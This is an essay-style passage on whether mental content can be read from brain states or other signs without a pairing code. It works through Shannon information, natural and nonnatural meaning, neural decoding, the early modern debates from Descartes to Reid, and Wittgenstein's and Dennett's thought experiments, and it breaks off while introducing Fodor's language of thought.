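# Can mental content be read from physical signs without knowing the code?

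## What it means to read a sign without its code

Mental content is what a thought, a perception or a wish is about. The thought that it is raining is about rain, and on the usual assumption some state of the thinker's brain carries that thought. Could someone who examined the brain state closely enough find out that it was about rain, or would she first need a rule that pairs brain states with contents? Philosophers have argued over this since at least the seventeenth century, and versions of the question now come up in work on lost scripts, animal calls, brain recordings and artificial neural networks.

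The problem arises even without a brain. Suppose a sealed device emits three signals, A, B and C, and an observer can measure everything about them, including their pitch, length, energy and order. After a week she knows that A makes up half of the output, that B and C make up a quarter each, and that C never comes straight after A. She can also calculate the average information per signal using the engineer Claude Shannon's measure, in which a rare signal carries more information than a common one. Ignoring order, the answer is 1.5 bits, provided there is no fourth signal she hasn't heard yet. She still doesn't know what A means. *The concepts of representation and information in explanatory theories of human behavior*, a review, points out that Shannon's measure takes no account of meaning, so the figure would be the same whether the device reported the temperature of a cellar, the price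 of copper or nothing.

### Signs, contents and codes

A sign is a physical state or mark that stands for something. The classic definition, given by the late antique Christian philosopher Augustine in *On Christian Doctrine*, is that a sign makes an impression on the senses and also brings something else to mind, as when people see a footprint and conclude that an animal has passed. According to Ortín Nadal's *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception* (2024), the Jesuit commentators of Coimbra, whose textbooks Descartes studied at school, defined a sign as anything that represents something other than itself "to a knowing power". Both definitions mention a mind to which the sign stands for something.

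Content is what a sign is about or means. For mental states, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists as content what people say, think, believe, desire and hope for. A code is the rule that pairs signs with contents. For the sealed device, the code would be a table with three rows, and the observer has only the left-hand column, which contains the signs.

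The word "code" can cause confusion because it is also used for the symbols themselves, as in *Codes, communication and cognition* (Harnad, 2019). Harnad notes that a computer handles symbols by rules that respond only to their shapes, and he concludes that "the meaning itself is not in the code". In the vocabulary above, he is saying that the marks do not contain the rule that pairs them with things. He was commenting on *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2019), which rejects talk of neural codes as a basis for theories of brain function. Harnad reports that part of the worry is that a coded signal seems to require a little reader in the head to decode it. A pairing rule does not require such a reader, because brain states could stand for things in a regular way without anyone inside looking them up.

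### Natural and conventional signs

Smoke is a sign of fire although nobody intends it as one, and Augustine called such signs natural. His conventional signs are those that living beings exchange to show each other what they feel, perceive or think. In terms of the code, a natural sign's pairing with its content does not depend on human agreement, while human agreement or use sets the pairing of a conventional sign, so the trumpet call that sends soldiers forward could just as well have ordered the retreat.

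Not everyone can read a natural sign on sight. A person who had never encountered fire, for example, would learn nothing about it from smoke. Nature set up the code that pairs smoke with fire, but that doesn't settle whether a newcomer could work it out.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, drew a related but different distinction, between natural and nonnatural meaning. Spots on a patient's skin naturally mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean it. Three rings on a bus bell nonnaturally mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that when the conductor is mistaken and half of the seats are empty. One can also say what somebody meant by the rings, which makes no sense for the spots. Grice thought this distinction better than the old one between natural and conventional signs, partly because certain gestures have nonnatural meaning without being conventional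 in any ordinary sense.

Grice's distinction and the older one classify brain states differently. People never agreed that a pattern of neural firing would stand for measles, as they agreed that "%" would stand for percent, so by the test of agreement a brain state is a natural sign. But the thought that Colleen has measles can be false, so by Grice's test its meaning is nonnatural, like that of the bus bell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* sorts the cases accordingly. Smoke and tree rings have natural meaning that no one assigned, while the symbols of an artificial language have nonnatural meaning that people assigned to them. Philosophers usually take thoughts to have nonnatural meaning that no one assigned. Someone trying to read a brain state cannot find what it is about merely by noting what is in front of the person at the time,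 because the person may be mistaken or thinking of something else.

A sign's appearance does not always show whether it is natural or deliberate. Grice considered the example of a frown. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate frown, which may involve the same muscle movements, can convey the same displeasure, but it does so reliably only if the onlooker takes it as intended to.

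### Why a correlation is not yet a content

Trees that are sensitive to moisture grow more cells under the bark in rainy years, so their rings vary with rainfall (University of Arizona, *The rings inside trees are beginning to tell a different story*, 2024). The number of rings also increases with the tree's age. A researcher who knows these regularities can learn a good deal about past weather from a stump, but that doesn't settle whether the stump represents the weather.

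The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a season so harsh that a tree adds no ring. Anyone who counts the rings will then get the tree's age wrong by a year. Globeistan's essay on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, *Wilfrid Sellars, sensory experience and the 'myth of the given'*, attributes the mistake to the person counting. The rings do not misrepresent the tree's age, because they were never about its age in the way that a sentence is about something. On this view, a thing has content only if it could misrepresent its subject.

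Being able to write down a code for a sign does not show that the sign has content. *Tree-ring semantics* (Rabern, 2017) set out to give tree sections a formal grammar, with one symbol each for the pith, the rings and the bark, and rules that assign meanings to the combinations. This is possible, but one could do the same for anything that correlates reliably with something else, such as the depth of a puddle. Ring width varies with rain, and so with cloud cover, soil moisture and the level of the nearest river. If correlation were enough for content, the ring would be about all of them.

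The same caution applies to neurons. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex that fire when an animal sees what we would call an edge, and many people have concluded that the cells represent edges. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) disputes this inference. If a cell's rate of firing never influenced any other process in the brain, that rate could not be part of the brain's code for edges, however well it tracked them. The rate might be a by-product, while the timing of the spikes carries the information the brain uses. The paper credits earlier researchers for claiming only to have found neural "correlates" of a perceptual decision.

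Correlation is still relevant. Some philosophers start from examples like smoke and tree rings and try to explain what must be added before a physical state is about something in the full sense. They disagree about what that addition is.

### Whether the facts settle the content, and whether anyone could find it

People often confuse the question of whether the physical facts settle what a sign is about with the question of whether a reader could find it out. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, separated the two. He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of what Karl believes, wants or means, but has every physical fact about him: the charge and mass of each particle, the forces he exerts, the light and sound he absorbs, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Lewis said he was using this interpreter to dramatise the question "how do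 the facts determine these facts?", not to ask how anyone could discover Karl's beliefs. He therefore set aside the limits of a real investigator, who has only a fraction of the data and may run out of time or memory.

He assumed that no two Karls could match in every physical respect but differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. He held that where the physical facts don't pick out one interpretation, there is nothing further to know. Others expect the physical facts to settle much less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents an argument, begun by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what a person means and believes. If that is right, a reader may fail to find the single true content of a sign because there isn't one. Realists about content set a stricter standard.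 *Radical interpretation and decision theory* assumes that there is a fact about what a person believes, and counts radical interpretation as possible only if the physical truths, together with the interpreter's principles, entail the correct interpretation.

The facts can also determine a sign's content when nobody could work it out from the sign alone. Suppose a sender encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. For every text of that length, some key would decrypt the ciphertext into that text, so an eavesdropper who has only the ciphertext cannot tell which text was sent. There is still a fact about what the message says, and the recipient's key helps to determine it.

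A similar point applies to a photograph of one of two identical twins, where nothing is secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the example from Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern causal theories. The picture looks as much like Trudy as like Judy. If it is a picture of Judy, that is because she stood in front of the camera. So someone can consistently hold that content is wholly physical and deny that it can be read off the sign, because the physical facts that determine it may lie in the sign's past or surroundings.

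### Who is reading

A brain state has at least two possible readers: the mind whose state it is, and an outsider, such as a scientist with a scanner. Ortín Nadal explains that the Coimbra commentators distinguished between two kinds of sign. Some signs, such as words, bring something to mind only if we are first aware of the signs themselves. Others help to produce knowledge without our being aware of them at all. If brain states are signs to their owner, they are presumably of the second kind, since people see trees and not the activity in their visual cortex. The scientist, however, is aware of the same states as objects on a screen.

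de-Wit and colleagues think that their field has confused the two positions. Most brain imaging, they argue, asks how the experimenter can interpret the recorded activity, when the question for neuroscience is whether the rest of the brain can make use of it. They illustrate the point with the wire that joins a temperature gauge to a heater. In one system the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each burst of current switches the heater to whichever state it was not in. In a third, only the timing of the pulses counts. An observer who measured the current perfectly, and never looked at the heater, could not tell which system she had. This is the position of the observer outside the sealed device.

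An experimenter may therefore extract from a recording something that the brain never uses, and may miss something it does use because the instrument does not detect it. *Letting the Brain Speak for itself* (2011) questions even successful readings, because in the usual experiment the observer chooses the stimuli and how to measure both them and the response, all on pragmatic grounds. A firm statistical relation between the two measures does not show that either matters to the animal. A patch of cortex that responds to another patch is a receiver only in the engineer's sense, and it is much less clear whether this amounts to a mind reading its own signs.

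### What the reader brings

Readers differ most in what they know beforehand, and "reading without the code" can describe three quite different feats.

Inspection alone means reading signs from their physical features, with no paired examples and no assumptions about what the signs concern. It is rarer than it seems, because apparent cases can depend on background knowledge. For example, someone who hears neighbours talking through a wall in a language she does not know can pick out pitch, rhythm and recurring sounds. If she feels sure that they are quarrelling, she is relying on what she knows about how angry people sound, so she is no longer working by inspection alone.

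Reading from structure means finding the code by matching relations among the signs to known relations among their contents. Suppose a guest finds a wall calendar in a language he cannot read. He assumes that it is an ordinary calendar with the months in order, counts the squares on each page, and sees that one page has only 28. That page must be February, and the order of the pages gives him the names of the other eleven months. If the pages fell out and got mixed up, he would have only the number of squares to go by. He could still find February, but seven months have 31 days and four have 30, and he could swap names within each group without contradicting his counts. That leaves 120,960 ways to assign the names. A rearrangement like this, which preserves all the recorded relations, is called a symmetry. A code is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate.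 The guest's assumptions matter as much as his counting, since he could learn nothing about months from the numbered squares if he did not know what a calendar was.

Lewis's interpreter belongs here too, despite his knowledge of physics, because he also uses general principles about persons. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does.

The third way is to learn from paired examples, cases in which the reader knows both the sign and its content. The owner of a new washing machine hears two beeps, goes to look, and finds that the cycle has ended. Another day she hears five and finds the door open. After a few trips she knows what each pattern means without looking. She may not be able to interpret a new pattern, such as seven beeps, unless the beeps follow some system. And she could learn what the beeps meant only because she could also check the machine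 itself. Researchers get their pairs in much the same way when they build decoders, which are procedures that take a recorded brain signal and return a content. They know the content from the picture they showed a volunteer or from what the volunteer told them.

### Three families of answer

In *The World and Other Writings*, Descartes compares the pairing between brain states and ideas to the pairing between words and things. Cartesians, his followers, hold that God or nature instituted the pairing between brain states and ideas, much as people instituted the one between words and things. Brain states could have been paired with different ideas, so nobody can deduce the idea from the brain state.

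Representationalists hold that inner states carry content and that this helps explain what people think and do, but they disagree about what fixes the content. For example, *Representation and mental representation* (Rupert, 2018) bases its account of what makes a physical structure a mental representation partly on Fred Dretske's views and partly on the role such representations play in cognitive science.

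Naturalists hold that causes, functions or structure fix mental content, and they try to explain how without using "means" or "is about". Most of them are also representationalists. Naturalists can still disagree about whether a reader would have to look at the state itself, at its relations to other states, or at the history that produced it.

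## How a mind could read the signs in its own brain: Descartes, Glanvill, Leibniz, Berkeley and Reid

The owner of a brain seems to have an easier job reading its states than a scientist does. The scientist needs a scanner and a theory, while the owner only has to open her eyes to see a tree. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries wanted to know how she does this. If motions in her brain are signs of trees, pains and colours, then either her mind knows the code, or it can get from the motions to the things they signify without knowing it.

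### Descartes on signs set up by nature

Descartes opens his *Treatise on Light*, the first part of *The World*, by doubting that our sensation of light is like whatever produces it in a flame or the sun. His physics gave him a reason to doubt it, because he held that matter has only size, shape and motion. A flame could therefore send only motion to the brain, and seeing brightness does not seem like a motion. He compares light to words, which regularly make us think of things they do not resemble, as "river" makes an English speaker think of a river. She need not even pay attention to the word, since, as Descartes remarks, we can understand perfectly well what someone said and then be unable to say which language it was in. If human convention can do this, he argues, nature could have set up a sign that gives us the sensation of light without resembling it.

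He adds two examples that don't involve language. Someone passes a feather over the lips of a child who is falling asleep, and the child feels a tickle, which is nothing like the feather. A soldier comes back from battle in pain and thinks he is wounded, until a surgeon takes off his armour and finds a strap pressing on him. If touch had given him an image of the strap, he would not have needed the surgeon. The examples support the claim that a sensation need not resemble its cause, but they give no reason to call the cause a sign, or to think the mind does anything with it like understanding a word.

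Descartes imagines a reader objecting that the ears give us only sounds, and that the mind then remembers what the sounds mean. He replies that in the same way the mind supplies the idea of light whenever the motion that signifies light touches the eye, and he moves on to another example "rather than waste time arguing". But his reply leaves out the remembering. An English speaker remembers what "river" means because she once learned it, but nobody ever taught her what a motion in her optic nerve means. Descartes knew how much words depend on memory. In *Conversation with Burman*, the record of a 1648 interview, he says he has to remember that the letters K-I-N-G stand for supreme power, because he couldn't work out their meaning from the letters themselves.

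Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) applies the model to pain. When something injures the foot, the nerves that run up through the leg, back and neck pull on the brain. The resulting motion in the brain gives the mind a sign to feel pain as if in the foot. God could have made the same motion inform the mind of the motion itself, a place halfway along the nerve, or something else entirely. Descartes thinks that God chose pain in the foot because it does most to preserve a healthy body. The arrangement sometimes misleads, because a nerve is like a taut cord, whose end moves the same way whether the cord is pulled from the middle or the far end. An irritation in the lower back can therefore make someone feel pain in an uninjured foot.

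An anatomist who measured the motion at the brain end of this cord could not tell from that motion alone whether the trouble began in the foot or the back, or whether the motion stood for the foot at all. If she also traced the nerve down to the foot, and assumed that a benevolent designer had matched sensations to bodily needs, she could guess that the motion was a warning of harm to the foot. She would still not know what the warning felt like unless she had felt pain herself.

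In the *Optics* (1637) Descartes also denied that we see by means of a resemblance between a picture in the brain and the scene before us, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". He had explained that anyone who looks at the back of a dead ox's eye can see a small picture of the scene in front of it, and he accepted that something of this picture reaches the brain and still resembles the scene. But he thought that the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul, and that nature has arranged for them to give it the right sensations. For example, people see sparks when something strikes them in the eye, even in the dark, and the same force might make them hear a sound if it affected the ear.

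### Glanvill's alphabet

The English clergyman Joseph Glanvill called Descartes "that wonder of men" but thought that nobody had explained this step. In *The Vanity of Dogmatizing* (1661), which catalogues what people do not know about themselves, he disputes the claim that the soul simply views the images in matter and observes other things in them. He asks "By what Art doth the soul read" that a certain stroke in the brain signifies a certain object. "Did we learn such an Alphabet in our Embryo-state?" he asks, and if we did, why are we unaware of it?

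Glanvill gives two examples of people who perceive signs without understanding them: someone who never learned to read sees the letters on a page, and an infant hears speech and watches the speaker's lips. He argues that even if the soul could perceive every motion in the brain, it would still need some further inference to get from the motions to the things they stand for. The same argument applies to a scientist using a scanner with perfect resolution, who would also need to infer what the motions stand for.

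Size raises a similar difficulty. The image of half the sky takes up no more room in the head than a walnut, so it is unclear how the soul could learn from it about anything so vast. Glanvill thinks the soul would need a kind of built-in geometry, since otherwise everything would look as crowded together as the images are. He says that Descartes's account, in which objects strike different fibres of the brain, needs the same hidden inference. But he doesn't find this explanation satisfying, since nobody can say what the inference consists of.

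It is hard to see how the soul could have learned the alphabet. The owner of the washing machine learned what its beeps meant by walking over and looking. An unborn soul would likewise have to encounter the object as well as the stroke, but on this theory objects reach the soul only through strokes, so it could never match one with the other. Touch could not help it check what it sees, because touch also arrives as strokes.

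The mind may instead have known the alphabet from the start, but then it has knowledge it cannot report, which Glanvill found hard to accept. Descartes had told Burman that we don't remember our thoughts from infancy because they left no traces in the brain. That could explain why nobody remembers learning the alphabet, but not why nobody can recite it now.

The same puzzle comes up in the other direction, when the soul moves the body. Physiologists of the time thought that a fine fluid, the animal spirits, ran through the nerves to the muscles. To move a finger, the soul would have to send the spirits down the right passages out of an enormous number. Glanvill says that unless the soul can see the body's anatomy, this is as hard to conceive as a blind man managing a game of chess. He also mentions a musician who plays a piece without attending to a single stroke, and attributes this to a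 secret art of the soul. But the example could instead show that someone can follow a rule reliably without consulting it.

### Why adding a reader does not help

Suppose that a pattern in Ana's brain stands for rain, and that Ana thinks of rain because an inner reader detects the pattern and knows what it stands for. The inner reader must then have a state of its own that is about the pattern and about rain. If a state is about something only when someone reads it, that state needs a second reader, whose state needs a third. However many readers we add, we never reach one whose state is about rain without being read. Giving the inner reader a table of patterns and meanings doesn't help, because the entries in the table are also signs, which it would have to know how to read.

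The regress depends on the premise that a state is about something only when someone reads it. Cartesians reject this premise for the soul. For them, having an idea of rain is already thinking of rain, so the soul doesn't have to interpret the idea. The regress therefore stops after one step, though Glanvill's question of how the soul takes that step remains. Someone who believes that the mind is the brain cannot stop the regress this way, because any reader she adds is also part of the brain.

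Another way to stop the regress is to replace the inner reader with a mechanism. As the cylinder of a barrel organ turns, its pins open valves and the organ plays a tune. The builder determined which note each pin plays, so nothing inside the organ has to look it up. A brain could respond to its own states in the same way. But the organ does not understand its pins, so anyone who gives this answer still has to explain why brain activity amounts to thinking of rain when a turning cylinder does not amount to thinking of a tune.

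### Signs that work without an observer

Ortín Nadal finds a reply to the regress in the scholastic vocabulary that Descartes learned at school. The Coimbra commentators called a sign "formal" if it produces knowledge without our being aware of the sign itself. If brain motions are formal signs, the soul does not observe them and work out what they mean. The illiterate man is then the wrong comparison, because he has to observe the sign he cannot read.

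Several commentators reject this way of reading Descartes. According to Ortín Nadal, Jonathan Bennett thinks that it reads too much into the text, and Raffaella De Rosa thinks that Descartes's ridicule of the idea that the mind inspects the brain rules out any model in which brain motions have meanings. Stephen Gaukroger objects that a cause works whether or not anyone recognises it, whereas a sign signifies only to someone who takes it as a sign. Ortín Nadal answers that in the tradition Descartes knew, a sign was itself a cause of thoughts, as smoke causes the idea of fire.

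This answers the claim that nothing can be both a sign and a cause, but smoke is a poor model for a brain motion. Smoke makes people think of fire only if they see or smell it and have come across fire before. A formal sign in the brain has to work without either condition, so it is unclear what calling it a sign adds to calling it a cause.

Ben-Yami, in *The Development of Descartes’ Idea of Representation by Correspondence* (2023), holds that Descartes meant nothing more than a cause in this passage. On his reading, Descartes mentions words only because they are causes that do not resemble their effects. He also holds that Descartes did not think of language as a medium that represents things. Slater, in *Word Made Flesh* (2023), defends the opposite view, that sensations are the meanings of signs made by the body, just as ideas are the meanings of words. But she does not claim that this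 explains how body and mind connect. She thinks Descartes compared the connection with something familiar because he thought a properly philosophical understanding of it was out of reach.

It is also unclear what the brain motion is supposed to signify. When two people talk, the speaker puts a thought into words and the listener recovers it. In a note to his translation of Descartes, Gaukroger points out that vision has no obvious counterpart to the speaker's thought. Descartes seems to treat the motion as a sign of the light we experience, but then nature would be signifying something that exists only in our minds. Ortín Nadal cites Gary Hatfield's reading, on which the motion varies with the sensation and also refers to the object, so that the sensation can stand for the object. A scientist who wants to decode the motion would have to decide whether she is looking for the sensation or the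 object, since a person with jaundice or yellow glasses may have a yellow sensation while looking at a white wall.

When Descartes took over the formal sign, he also lost a partial explanation of why it presents what it does. The Coimbra commentators identified formal signs in perception with sensible species, forms that an object passes on to the perceiver without its matter. On their theory, someone looking at an apple was in a state that shared a form with the apple, which gave some reason why that state should present an apple and not a pear. Descartes rejected the species but kept the unobserved sign, so only the institution of nature pairs the motion with the idea. Ortín Nadal concedes that Descartes has no account of how the mind interprets, how mental states come to have the meaning that the mind responds to, or why these pairings hold and not others.

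Even if the reply succeeds, it does not help anyone else read the brain. The brain's owner passes from the motion to the idea because of her constitution, and she cannot tell a scientist how, since she never observed the motion. The scientist presumably has the same kind of constitution, but it is no use to him here, because he sees the motion on a screen rather than having it in his own brain.

### Leibniz on expression

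Descartes had also come close to a less arbitrary kind of pairing. In a passage of the *Optics* that Ben-Yami quotes, he notes that an engraving drawn in perspective often represents a circle better by an oval than by another circle. Ben-Yami traces the idea of representing by correspondence to Descartes's early mathematics. In notes from 1619 and 1620, Descartes set out to solve x³ = x + 2 using a hinged compass whose sliding rulers form a chain of similar triangles. If the first length along the chain counts as 1, the next three are x, x² and x³. He opens the compass until the last length exceeds the second by 2, and the second length is then the answer, about 1.52. The relations among the lengths match the relations among the numbers, even though pieces of metal don't resemble numbers. Someone who found the compass open could measure every ratio between the lengths and still not know which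 length counted as 1.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made such correspondences central to his account of sensation. He wrote the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, not published until 1765, as a reply to John Locke. Locke had said that God could attach ideas to motions that do not resemble them, as he attached pain to the motion of steel cutting flesh. Leibniz answered that God does not act in such a disorderly way. He held that a sensation has a certain resemblance to the motion behind it because it expresses that motion through an orderly relation, as an ellipse expresses the circle of which it is a projection. Every point on the ellipse corresponds by rule to a point on the circle. He allowed that pain does not resemble a pin, but said it may closely resemble the motions that the pin causes in the body. In his view, we do not notice the resemblance because the sensation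 combines too many small perceptions for us to tell apart, much as green looks simple even when it comes from mixing blue and yellow.

If Leibniz is right, a reader should be able to learn something about a sensation from the structure of the brain motion. His own example shows how much else she would have to know. Suppose light falls straight onto a wall and a round hoop of radius 5 hangs in front of it, tilted by about 53 degrees. Its shadow is an ellipse that measures 5 from the centre one way and 3 the other, because the cosine of the angle is 0.6. Someone who knows that the hoop is round can calculate the tilt from the shadow, although she cannot tell whether the top leans towards the wall or away from it. If she doesn't know that the hoop is round, the shadow might come from an untilted oval hoop.

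Leibniz did not need an inner reader, because he denied that the brain acts on the soul. He thought God had set the two to agree, like a pair of well-made clocks. But expression, his term for this kind of regular correspondence, is too common to settle what a thought is about. A circle and an ellipse express each other, and Leibniz believed that every soul expresses the entire universe. So something else must single out the tree that Ana is thinking of. Modern theories based on structural resemblance face the same difficulty.

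### Berkeley on the language of vision

Leibniz tried to make the signs less arbitrary, but the Irish philosopher George Berkeley accepted that they were arbitrary and argued that we learn what they mean. He opposed the view that the mind uses geometry to judge distance. Descartes had compared a person's two eyes to a blind man holding two crossed sticks. If the man knows how far apart his hands are and the angle of each stick, he can tell where the sticks cross "as if by a natural geometry". Likewise, if someone's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and each makes an angle of 87 degrees with the line between them, the thing she is looking at is about 57 centimetres away. Descartes called this a simple act of the imagination that involves a kind of reasoning like a surveyor's.

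Berkeley's *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology) rejects this account. He says that the lines and angles do not exist in nature, that mathematicians invented them to treat optics geometrically, and that they would not explain how we see distance even if they did exist and the mind could perceive them. He also argues that we cannot perceive one idea by means of another that we do not perceive, and that nobody is conscious of measuring angles. In his view, we judge distance by things we do notice, such as the feeling of turning our eyes and the blur of an object held too close.

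Nothing in the blur indicates nearness. Berkeley compares it to a blush, which we would no more take for a sign of shame than of gladness if experience had not taught us. We learn what the blur means by reaching and walking, because touch and movement tell us how far away things are. Sight is therefore a language that we learn from paired examples of looks and reaches. This avoids Glanvill's problem about learning, because the perceiver experiences both the sign and what it signifies. It does not work for motions in the brain, which nobody experiences. Berkeley came to deny that matter exists, so on his later view there were no motions behind our ideas for the soul to read. In Slater's summary of that view, God is the author of the language of vision, and its grammar accounts for the regularities in what we perceive, such as smoke following fire.

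Berkeley allowed that a visible shape can suit a tangible one. He wrote that a visible square is fitter than a visible circle to stand for a tangible square, because it has four distinct parts to mark the four sides. He compared this to spelling. It is arbitrary that letters stand for sounds, but once people have settled that, it is not arbitrary which letters spell a given word. A reader who knows part of an arbitrary code may therefore be able to work out more of it. William Molyneux had asked Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a globe by touch, would know which was which on first seeing them, and experimenters have since tried to find out.

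### Reid on signs we understand without learning

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid adopted the comparison between perception and language in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), but he denied that we learn all the signs from experience. He thought we learn the connections that natural science studies, such as that between smoke and fire, but understand some faces, tones of voice and gestures without being taught. An angry face can frighten an infant, and a smile can soothe it, before anyone has taught it what they mean. Reid also thought that some sensations give us the very idea of what they signify. When we press a hand against a table, we hardly notice the sensation but immediately think of something hard. The sensation is nothing like hardness, which Reid took to be the firm cohesion of a body's parts, and we couldn't get from one to the other by reasoning. Reid said that the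 sensation brings hardness to mind by "a natural kind of magic".

Reid argued that people must understand some signs without learning them by agreement. People can give words their meanings only by agreeing on them, and they cannot reach an agreement unless they already share some signs. So a natural language must exist before an artificial one can. If every code had to be agreed on, each would require an earlier code, and Reid stopped this regress by appealing to the human constitution.

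Reid held that the signs in perception are sensations, not the impressions on the nerves and brain that precede them. He accepted that those impressions are necessary, but he thought we are not conscious of them and rejected the view that the mind perceives images in the brain. He therefore did not have to explain how the soul reads the impressions. He said that our constitution makes us think of hardness, but he did not explain how. In this respect, his natural magic explains no more than Descartes's institution of nature.

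Reid's disagreement with Berkeley is easier to test. Berkeley's view implies that an infant has to learn which faces go with which feelings, while Reid's implies that it should respond suitably to some faces before it has had the chance to learn. If Reid was right, an infant frightened by an angry face would be reading someone else's state of mind from a physical sign, without any examples of its own of faces paired with feelings. It could do this because it was born ready to respond to angry faces, whereas people have no inborn response to a scan of an angry person's brain.

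## Thought experiments about an outsider reading thoughts from a brain

In section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that can think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, remarks that it is unclear exactly how the argument works. It concerns perception more than content. Leibniz denied that shapes and motions could explain why anything perceives at all, and he did not ask whether the visitor could tell a perception of a tree from a perception of a church. A visitor who grants that the mill is thinking still has to find out what it is thinking about, and several twentieth-century philosophers doubted that she could do so by studying the machinery.

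### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein found it natural to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off brain processes. He dictated these remarks in 1947, and his editors later published them in *Zettel*. Klagge quotes them in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*. Wittgenstein assumes that when someone talks or writes, impulses leave the brain in an order that matches the words. But he asks why that order should continue further into the brain, and why it should not arise "out of chaos".

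Wittgenstein compares this to a plant whose seeds always grow into plants of the same kind, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. To predict what will grow, one has to know where the seed came from. Van Gennip's *On the Origin and Compilation of ‘Cause and Effect’* describes an earlier version, from a 1937 manuscript, with two kinds of plant. Nobody who examines their seeds finds a difference, yet each seed grows into its parent's kind. We feel that there must be a hidden difference. Wittgenstein thought that this "must" expresses our ideal of causal explanation, and that only an experiment could show whether a difference exists.

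Suppose the two seeds are identical down to the last particle and have the same soil and weather. The parent plant then affects what grows in spring without having left any mark on the seed in winter. We normally assume that the past affects the future only through what it leaves in the present, but Wittgenstein was willing to give up that assumption. He asks why a law of nature should not connect the first and last states of a system while skipping the state in between. He raises the same question about memory, asking why his nervous system must have stored anything in the meantime if he recognises a man he met years ago and recalls the man's name.

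Wittgenstein gives no evidence that brains work like this, and readers disagree about whether he meant it as a hypothesis about brains. Real seeds of different species differ inside because their DNA differs. Brain injuries that destroy memories suggest that the brain stores something. This isn't conclusive, since a flat battery silences a radio even though it never stored the programme, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that there are memory traces.

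In Wittgenstein's case, a scientist who knew only the present state of a brain couldn't predict what its owner will say. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that the past helps to settle what a thought is about, as it does for the photograph of Judy. If that claim is true, the scientist could predict everything the owner will say and still not know what the words are about.

### Dennett on brain writing

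The American philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether the brain stores beliefs as sentences that a scientist could learn to read, though he did not question that the brain's present state controls behaviour. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), he imagined an art critic named Sam who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and want to help his son, or his love for his son may keep him from seeing that they are bad. If he knows, he will never admit it, so he will behave the same way in either case. Yet most people feel that Sam must believe one thing or the other, and that his brain ought to show which.

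A scientist might try to find out what belief Sam is hiding by recording his brain while he expresses beliefs that he holds openly. She would use these pairs of recordings and stated beliefs to work out how his brain stores beliefs, hoping that the same code would let her read the hidden one.

Dennett listed what would have to be true for this to work. The inner language would need a grammar, so that someone who knew its finite vocabulary could read sentences she had not seen before. Different inner words would have to differ physically in a way that some instrument could detect. The sentences would mostly have to agree with one another and with what Sam plainly believes. Otherwise the scientist would have found a curiosity, which Dennett compares to the Lord's Prayer in a man's freckles. And some mechanism in Sam's brain would have to use the sentences to guide what he does. Dennett mentions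 a signal in locusts that accurately tracks wing position but apparently isn't used, since the insects flew as well as before when experimenters replaced it with random input.

Dennett then supposes that the scientist can write in the code as well as read it. She rewires the brain of a man called Tom to insert the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may catch himself and say that he has no brother, in which case the belief has vanished as soon as he thought about it. Or he may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland, in which case he seems to be repeating a sentence that he does not understand. He does not believe that he has a brother in either case. In a later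 talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett adds a third outcome, in which a surgeon's patient makes up further details. He says that the brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi, and has a wife and two children, so the surgeon has produced a group of beliefs rather than one.

Dennett concludes that nobody can have such a belief by itself. Someone who believes that he has a brother in Cleveland must also believe that he is not an only child, that his parents had another son, that the brother is a person, and so on. A sentence, however, can be written down without any others. Dennett admits that this does not show that brain writing is impossible. A defender can say that an inner sentence is one part of having a belief, and counts as a belief only when it is connected to many others. Even so, a reader who found the sentence about Cleveland in Tom's brain, but nothing that went with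 it, could not conclude that Tom believed it.

The brain also has too little room to store a separate sentence for every belief. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought this far too low if every belief needs its own sentence, since he also believed that salt is not sugar, that New York is not on the moon, and that twenty plus twenty is forty. There is no end to such beliefs. The brain could store a core of sentences and derive the others when it needed them, but the mechanism that derives them must have information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from what. If the brain stores this information as sentences too, it needs another mechanism to use those, and so on. Some of what a person knows must therefore be built into the way the brain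 works, and someone reading the stored sentences would not find it there.

Dennett thought the hypothesis more plausible for judgments, by which he meant the definite thoughts that occur to us one at a time. But reading Sam's judgments would not settle what he believes. Even if the scientist read Sam's dying thought, that he has at least fathered a great artist, Sam might be deceiving himself. Dennett then asks why we were so sure that Sam had one belief and not the other, if both explain everything he does equally well.

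### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the opposite view, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that we think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. On this theory, believing that it is raining consists of having an inner sentence with that meaning, in the right relation to one's other inner sentences and behaviour. Reasoning is a physical process that changes these sentences according to their form, much as a computer manipulates symbols.

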